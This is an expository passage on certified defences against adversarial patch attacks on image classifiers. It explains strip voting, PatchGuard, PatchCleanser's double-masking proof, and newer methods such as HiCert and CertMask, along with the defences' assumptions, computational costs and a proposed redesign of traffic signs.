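On CIFAR-10, strip voting had a certified accuracy of 57.58% against a 5 × 5 patch and a clean accuracy of 83.82%, far above the method of ranges. For ImageNet, Levine and Feizi used strips 25 pixels wide against a 42 × 42 patch and certified 13.9% of 1,000 test pictures, with 44.6% clean accuracy. Local gradients smoothing kept only 14% accuracy against one particular attack with a patch of the same size, and a better attack might lower that figure, whereas no attack with a patch of that size can lower the certified 13.9%.

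A narrow strip often shows too little of an object to identify it, which limits both figures. A later version, *Smoothed ViT*, classified the strips with vision transformers. According to *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023), this raised certified accuracy considerably and took less computation. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) still uses strips, applying them to classifiers that return several likely labels instead of one.

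### Small receptive fields

*PatchGuard*, by Xiang and colleagues, uses a similar idea inside a single network. It uses networks in which each local score has a small receptive field, which is the part of the picture that can affect that score. In most networks, the receptive field grows with each layer until a patch can influence almost every score.

If each local score depends on a square 17 pixels wide, and neighbouring squares start 8 pixels apart, a 224 × 224 image has 26 × 26, or 676, local scores. A 32 × 32 patch can touch at most 6 × 6, or 36, of them, so at least 640 are unaffected.

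That limit is not enough on its own because one extreme score can outweigh all the others, as in the earlier banana example. *Clipped BagNet*, a defence from the same year, limits the size of each local score. With a cap of 10 points, the patched position could no longer overturn the combined 240 points for "banana". *PatchGuard* instead removes a suspiciously influential group of neighbouring scores before adding up the rest. If it removes the patch's group, "banana" wins easily. An attacker who makes the patch less conspicuous to avoid removal also reduces its influence.

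These defences also reduce accuracy, because a score that depends on 17 pixels can reflect fur but not the outline of a dog. By 2021, the best certified defences of this kind classified only about 55% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly, while undefended networks reached 80% to 90%. Certified accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, so it was also limited to about 55%.

### Masking the picture twice

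*PatchCleanser*, also by Xiang and colleagues, avoids the problem by leaving the classifier unrestricted. It covers parts of the image with blank masks and compares the resulting predictions. One of the masks hides the whole patch, but it is hard to tell which, because the attacker may control the predictions on all the other masked images.

The defender first needs a set of masks that is certain to cover the patch wherever it lies. For a picture $n$ pixels wide, a patch of width $p$ and $k$ mask positions in each direction, the step $s$ between masks and the mask width $w$ are

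$$s=\Big\lceil \frac{n-p+1}{k}\Big\rceil, \qquad w=p+s-1$$

With $n = 224$, $p = 32$ and $k = 6$, the step is 33 pixels and each mask is 64 pixels wide. Neighbouring masks overlap by 31 pixels, so a 32-pixel patch cannot lie across the gap between them without one mask covering it completely. This gives 36 masks. The procedure is then:

1. Apply each mask separately and classify the 36 masked pictures. If all the labels agree, output that label.
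2. Otherwise, note the most common label and examine every picture that received a different one. Keep its first mask in place, add each of the 36 masks in turn, and classify the results.
3. If all 36 new labels agree with the label from the first mask, output that label. If they don't, discard it and go on to the next dissenting picture.
4. If no dissenting label passes, output the most common label from step 1.

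To certify a test picture, the defender takes the clean version and checks every pair of masks. If the classifier gives the correct label each time, no patch of the assumed size can make the procedure output a wrong one. There are three ways it could go wrong, and each leads to a contradiction:

- **All 36 first labels agree on a wrong label.** At least one mask hides the entire patch. That masked picture is identical to a masked clean picture, and the check established that it gets the correct label.
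- **A wrong dissenting label passes the second round.** One of the second masks hides the patch, so at least one of the 36 new labels is correct and disagrees with the wrong one.
- **The procedure falls back on a wrong majority.** The picture whose first mask hides the patch has the correct label, so it is a dissenter. All its second-round pictures are clean ones with two masks, so all 36 labels are correct. The procedure would have output the correct label in step 3.

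The proof holds even if the attacker knows the whole procedure and every weight of the network. For a 2% patch on ImageNet, *PatchCleanser* had a clean accuracy of 83.9% and a certified accuracy of 62.1%. The 21.8-point gap consists of pictures that were classified correctly but failed the check. Failing the check shows only that the proof doesn't apply, so an attacker can't necessarily fool the classifier on all of these pictures. In some cases, a pair of masks, which can hide up to 16% of the picture, may have covered the object.

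Mask size also affects the comparison with Concept-Based Masking. Mehrotra and colleagues report that *PatchCleanser* restored 91.2% of the pictures attacked with a 2% patch, against 96.0% for Concept-Based Masking, their own filter. To make the set-ups comparable, they reduced *PatchCleanser*'s masks from six to three. If those numbers count positions in each direction, as the usual setting suggests, each mask grew from 64 to 96 pixels across, or from 8% to 18% of the picture. Larger masks hide more of the object, so *PatchCleanser* would probably have done better with its normal set. It also provides a guarantee for many of the pictures, which the filter does not.

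### Certified results in 2025 and 2026

Papers on some newer methods report higher figures, but often for an easier goal. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports the highest recent result found for a 2% patch on ImageNet. Its method, HiCert, reaches a certified accuracy of 73.6% with a ResNet and 70.1% with a vision transformer. Three earlier methods in the same comparison reach 55.9% and 64.9%.

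HiCert certifies detection. It guarantees that an attack cannot produce a wrong label without triggering a warning, whereas *PatchCleanser* has to output the correct label. A simple detector needs only one round of masks. If every singly masked clean picture gets the correct label, an attacked picture always has at least one correct masked prediction, which will differ from any wrong label. The system can then raise an alarm without working out which prediction to trust. HiCert also has a trade-off between how many pictures it certifies and how often it raises false alarms.

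A warning is useful at a staffed checkpoint but much less useful in a car with no driver, and an attacker who wants to stop a system from working can trigger the warning on purpose. The 73.6% and 62.1% figures measure different things, so the higher figure is not an improvement.

*CertMask* claims up to 13.4 percentage points more certified accuracy than *PatchCleanser* in recovering the correct label, with clean accuracy almost equal to an undefended model's. It uses one round of masks, arranged so that at least $k$ of them cover any possible patch. If the predictions for the masked images disagree and one label appears exactly $k$ times, the method outputs that label.

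Under this rule, an attacker who controls the other predictions might make a wrong label also appear exactly $k$ times, or make the correct label appear once too often. The description of the method doesn't explain why this cannot happen and leaves the proofs to a supplement. The gain is best treated as a claim until others have checked it.

*MRCert*, published in October 2026, treats PatchCURE, a masking defence from 2024, as the state of the art among masking methods. It also tries to close a different gap in the earlier guarantees by certifying pictures after deployment, when they may already contain a patch. Certifying a picture with *PatchCleanser* requires its clean version and true label, so the 62.1% describes test pictures, and an operator cannot use it to determine whether a new picture is safe.

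### What the proofs assume

All these guarantees assume a maximum patch size, and most also assume a single patch. If the patch is a few pixels wider than the defender assumed, there may be no mask that hides it, in which case every step of the *PatchCleanser* argument fails. The defender can assume a larger patch, but must then use larger masks or require a larger lead in the vote, so fewer images will qualify for the guarantee.

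A second patch is just as damaging. In the strip example, two 32-pixel patches can touch 100 strips, so the winning label must lead by more than 200 of the 224 votes. Xiang and colleagues also analyse multiple patches and other rectangular shapes for *PatchCleanser*, but their main results are for a single square patch.

A patch's shape can matter more than its area. A horizontal line one pixel high and 224 pixels long covers less than 0.5% of the picture, but it touches every vertical strip, so the vote gives no guarantee against it. Chiang and colleagues' method of ranges was less sensitive to shape. They trained it on squares, then certified it for other shapes of about 25 pixels on CIFAR-10. Certified accuracy fell from 30.3% for squares to 25.1% for the worst shape.

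The best-known physical attacks fit these assumptions badly. Eyeglass frames cover only about 6.5% of a face image, but a square that encloses them is much larger. The road-sign attack of 2017 used several separate stickers. A certificate for one 2% square covers neither attack. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) raises a similar problem with medical images, where damage may be irregular or spread over several places.

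### What the proofs cost

An undefended classifier makes one prediction per picture. With the settings above, strip voting makes 224. *PatchCleanser* makes 36 if all the first labels agree. At worst, 35 of the 36 first predictions dissent and each needs another 36, for a total of 1,296. For a camera that records 30 pictures a second, *PatchCleanser* therefore makes 1,080 predictions a second at best and 38,880 at worst.

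Clean pictures usually cause few disagreements, so the average amount of computation is close to the lower figure. But attacked pictures do cause disagreements, so an attacker who cannot change the label might still slow the system down. A defender can use fewer masks, but each mask must then be larger, which makes the predictions less accurate.

*CertMask* presents its single round of masking as the answer to this, since the computation grows in proportion to the number of masks instead of with the square. But it needs more masks because it covers every patch several times. By its own formula, covering each 32-pixel patch four times with 64-pixel masks takes 196 masks, far below 1,296 but more than five times what *PatchCleanser* needs for a typical clean picture. Xiang and colleagues had already described a variant of *PatchCleanser* with the same guarantee and computation proportional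 to the number of masks, though its clean accuracy was lower.

### Changing the object

The defences so far change the classifier or the picture. Traffic signs themselves can also be changed, because a public authority decides what they look like. *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024) changes the signs' symbols and colours so that a classifier can tell them apart more reliably when a sticker covers part of one. The new designs still have to make sense to drivers, and the method works together with adversarial training.

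Some traffic signs differ only in a small detail. If two speed limit signs differ in a single digit, a sticker over that digit hides most of the evidence for the right answer, and no classifier can recover what is hidden. Designing signs to differ across their whole area would leave some of the difference visible around the sticker.

The researchers tested the new signs only with digitally simulated stickers covering about 5% of the image. They did not print the signs, put stickers on them and film them from a moving car. Carmakers can install a new classifier by software update, but new signs would also have to replace the old ones at every roadside, and cars and drivers would have to learn to read both in the meantime.
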